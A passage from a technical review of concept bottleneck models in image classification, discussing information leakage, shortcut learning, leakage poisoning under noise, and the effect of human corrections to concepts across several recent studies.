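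| HCBM | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 34.9% | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Background concepts deleted | 36.1% | 11.7% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Retrained on bird concepts only | 82.7% | 41.3% | 68.1% | 98.9% |

Deletion alone made the model predict "landbird" for most photographs, which raised accuracy on landbirds on water by almost 40 points. Viewed alone, that gain could wrongly suggest that the shortcut was gone. Retraining gave a smaller but real improvement on both unusual pairings.

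After retraining, the linear model's accuracy also rose, to 74.5% for landbirds on water and 35.2% for waterbirds on land. Its printed results after deletion alone, 100% accuracy on both usual pairings and 0% on both unusual ones, are hard to believe. A model that used only the background would score this way, but this model's background concepts had just been deleted.

Even after retraining, HCBM recognized twice as many waterbirds on water as on land, although all its remaining concepts described birds. CLIP scores the whole photograph for "hooked seabird beak", so the score can rise when there is sea in the picture. If it does, the background affects the predicted label through a concept nominally about the bird, which is a form of leakage.

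### Detecting leakage

Leakage is easier to notice when a concept has nothing to do with the class. On CIFAR-10, the linear model of Bénard and colleagues used "horse's foot" as evidence for a frog and "galley" as evidence for a cat. Setting 13 such contributions to zero lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. HCBM used five irrelevant concepts, and deleting them lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that deleting 13 concepts would probably lower accuracy more than deleting five anyway.

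In formal terms, concept $i$ leaks information about the label when its predicted value $\hat C_i$ carries more of it than the true value $C_i$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between training images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the class, so a model that uses only what the concepts mean should score no better than chance (10% on CIFAR-10), and any higher accuracy comes from leakage.

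Correcting the concepts also tests for leakage. Replacing predicted concept values with true ones should improve accuracy, so a fall suggests that the correction overwrote useful information the predicted values had carried. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found such a fall in an earlier model. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), jointly trained CBMs lost accuracy partway through a series of corrections, while versions with an added information bottleneck penalty improved at every step. These tests used data without a deliberate distribution shift, so they don't show whether leakage does more harm on unfamiliar data.

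### Why models have bypasses

Designers often allow leakage on purpose, because people rarely label every concept that a task needs. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much an incomplete set of concepts hurts performance. They trained models to recognize 200 bird species using either all 112 concepts or a random quarter of them. They did the same for 50 kinds of animals, using either all 85 concepts or a tenth of them.

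| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

The plain CBM lost 11 to 15 points when concepts were missing, while the other models lost little or nothing. The hybrid CBM has a bypass, a set of extra numbers with no concept labels that go straight to the last layer. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number:

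$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, c_i^{+}(x) + (1-\hat p_i)\, c_i^{-}(x).$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, and $c_i^{+}(x)$ and $c_i^{-}(x)$ are the vectors for "present" and "absent". The network computes both vectors from the image $x$, so they can also carry information about the bird that no listed concept covers.

### Correcting every concept in a noisy image

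Correcting a concept in a plain CBM replaces its predicted value with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once a person has corrected every concept, the last layer receives the same input whether the image was clean or noisy, so accuracy is the same in both cases.

In a CEM, a correction sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The selected vector is still computed from the noisy image. If the noise pushes it outside the range that occurred in training, the last layer may produce the wrong output even though the concept is now correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues named this leakage poisoning. They added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and found that a fully corrected CEM was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. In a two-dimensional map of its bottleneck vectors, the noisy images still formed a separate cluster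 after every correction.

To remain accurate after a correction, any model that makes up for missing concepts has to keep some information from the image that isn't in the corrected concepts, and noise can affect that information.

By the end, a person has supplied every concept and the plain CBM's encoder no longer contributes anything, so the model's recovery isn't evidence that the encoder is robust. With the full list of bird concepts, the corrected values determine the species, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels. The corrections in the coloured-digit experiment of De Felice and colleagues supplied the answer in a similar way. The noise test also assumes that a person can still recognize the concepts in an image that is too noisy for the network.

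Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that after someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those corrected concepts. If it is less accurate, the other information it takes from the image is lowering its accuracy overall.

### MixCEM's uncertainty gate

MixCEM, their own model, splits each vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the image:

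$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar c_i^{\,\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

The constant $\bar c_i^{\,\pm}$ is the same for every image, and $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ carries the extra information. $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept prediction, so the factor multiplying $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ shrinks as the model becomes less certain. The factor is 0.92 at a predicted probability of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9, and 0 at 0.5. Noise usually makes concept predictions less certain, so MixCEM behaves more like a plain CBM on noisy images.

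Training supports this in two ways. An extra loss penalizes wrong labels when the model predicts from only the constant vectors and the true concepts, so those vectors have to be useful by themselves. Training also randomly deletes some of the image-dependent parts so that the last layer learns to work without them.

On bird images with 5% of the pixels corrupted and only a quarter of the concepts available, MixCEM reached 29.7% accuracy before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for CEM. Both had lost much of their accuracy, having scored above 74% on clean images. Corrections widened the gap between the models. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over CEM. MixCEM met their minimum standard on most tasks but not on CIFAR-10, where the concept labels came from CLIP and were unreliable. With incomplete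 concepts, full correction didn't always restore MixCEM's accuracy on clean images.

The gate is less suited to a correlation shift. Given a sharp photograph of a waterbird on land, the model may be confident about every concept, and the gate then lets all the misleading background information through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this kind of shift on TravelingBirds, a dataset in which Koh and colleagues had switched the backgrounds. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of CEM trained with simulated corrections.

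However, with the full list and no corrections, a model called ProbCBM did better than MixCEM. ProbCBM has no such gate but also uses constant vectors for its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that constant vectors help against shortcuts because they block information that doesn't belong to a concept. That explanation fits both results, but neither comparison isolates the effect of constant vectors, because the models also differ in other ways.

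### The case for leakage

A year later, the first author of that work argued that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. With $R$ for the extra information and $\bar C_i$ for the part of the representation that a correction changes, the conditions are

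$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. Under the first, called sufficiency, the extra part contains everything in the image that helps to predict the label and isn't in the concepts. Under the second, localization, what concept $i$ adds about the label sits in the part that a correction overwrites, and not somewhere out of reach.

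To encourage this, the paper adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels after all the concepts have received their true values. The main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 extra numbers and this loss reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without leakage. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM, and its accuracy rose as people corrected them.

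The leaky model also gave the most weight to mostly the same concepts as the leak-free model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the last layer. The lists for the leaky and leak-free models shared 4.3 entries on average, compared with 4.5 for two leak-free models trained from different random seeds. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that its explanations are complete. Even if each of the 500 extra numbers has a small weight, together they can determine many predictions, and the large gain in accuracy suggests that they do. If one of them depends on the background, someone reading the concept scores won't see that.

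All the paper's experiments use data from the training distribution. The paper acknowledges that leakage may make corrections less effective under distribution shift and may help a model learn shortcuts, though it describes shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Its findings therefore don't contradict the results on leakage poisoning.

### When a correct concept makes the prediction worse

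Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions in that defence don't guarantee safe corrections. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by an arbitrarily large amount even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds to within any chosen tolerance.

Correcting a concept can make the estimate worse when two mistakes had cancelled out. Suppose a model estimates a value as 4 times a concept plus an extra number from the bypass, and the true answer is 10. The concept is present, but the model predicts 0 for it and has learned to compensate with an extra number of 10, so the estimate is right. If someone corrects the concept to 1, the estimate becomes 14. The conditions describe only what information the representation contains, but the harm depends on how the last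 layer combines that information.

In practice, people will correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore tracked the model's loss through whole sequences of corrections. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and applied corrections in 512 random orders. With the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, correcting all 50 concepts improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

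They then added a second loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the label loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy, which was about 78% for every version. The average worst increase within a sequence fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Both figures are small, so the 91.2% shows that harm was common but not that it was severe.

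Verghese and colleagues used unshifted images. They argue that corrections create unfamiliar inputs, because the last layer was never trained on a true value for one concept combined with uncorrected values for the others and an extra part computed from the original image. If so, editing a model to diagnose it and correcting it during use both give the last layer unfamiliar inputs. Adding a loss that trains the model on partly corrected inputs makes them more familiar, but the training corrected concepts in random order, whereas a real user would choose which ones to check.

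### Robots with unfamiliar feet

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial datasets in which they controlled the rule that links concepts to labels. One dataset contains pictures of two types of robots, and the shape of a robot's body parts determines its type. The robots have ten kinds of feet, five pointed and five flat. Only six kinds appeared in training, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four, so the test includes a distribution shift.

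The experiment compared two lists of concepts. One has a single concept for whether the feet are pointed or flat, as in the true rule. The other has a separate concept for each of the six kinds of feet in the training data, as annotators might write after looking at those pictures. The table shows a plain CBM's accuracy after a person corrects every concept.

| Concept list | Familiar feet | Unfamiliar feet |
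|---|---|---|
| One concept for foot shape | 93% | 91% |
| Six kinds of feet | 92% | 77% |

With the longer list, all six foot concepts are correctly marked "absent" for a robot with unfamiliar feet, so the last layer has no information about whether the feet are pointed. Corrections can't add a concept that isn't on the list. An ordinary network reached 88% on the whole test set, about 2 points more than the fully corrected CBM with the longer list.

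Skirzyński and colleagues also added a control for leakage. They replaced each concept score with the model's own binary prediction, so a score of 0.8 became 1. This removes any extra information in the exact score without correcting any predictions. When language models or CLIP had chosen or labelled the concepts, this lowered accuracy about as much as inserting the true values did. With CLIP's labels, for instance, full correction took the plain CBM from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell because the model depended on the exact scores, which any edit destroyed, and not because the true values were misleading.

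The benefit of corrections also depends on which mistakes the person or system making them makes. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Across the two concept lists, the expert's answers gave the plain CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, and the language model's gave it 11%. With the list from the true rule, the language model's answers made the CBM slightly less accurate. The language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

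A bypass could in principle have carried the missing foot shape, but none of the three models that had one beat the ordinary network after correction. Skirzyński and colleagues used a probe to find out why for CEM. The probe recovered the foot shape from CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy when it was trained on robots with unfamiliar feet, but with between 30% and 90% accuracy when it was trained on robots with familiar feet and then applied to the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the foot shape, but a classifier that had seen only familiar feet couldn't recover it reliably.
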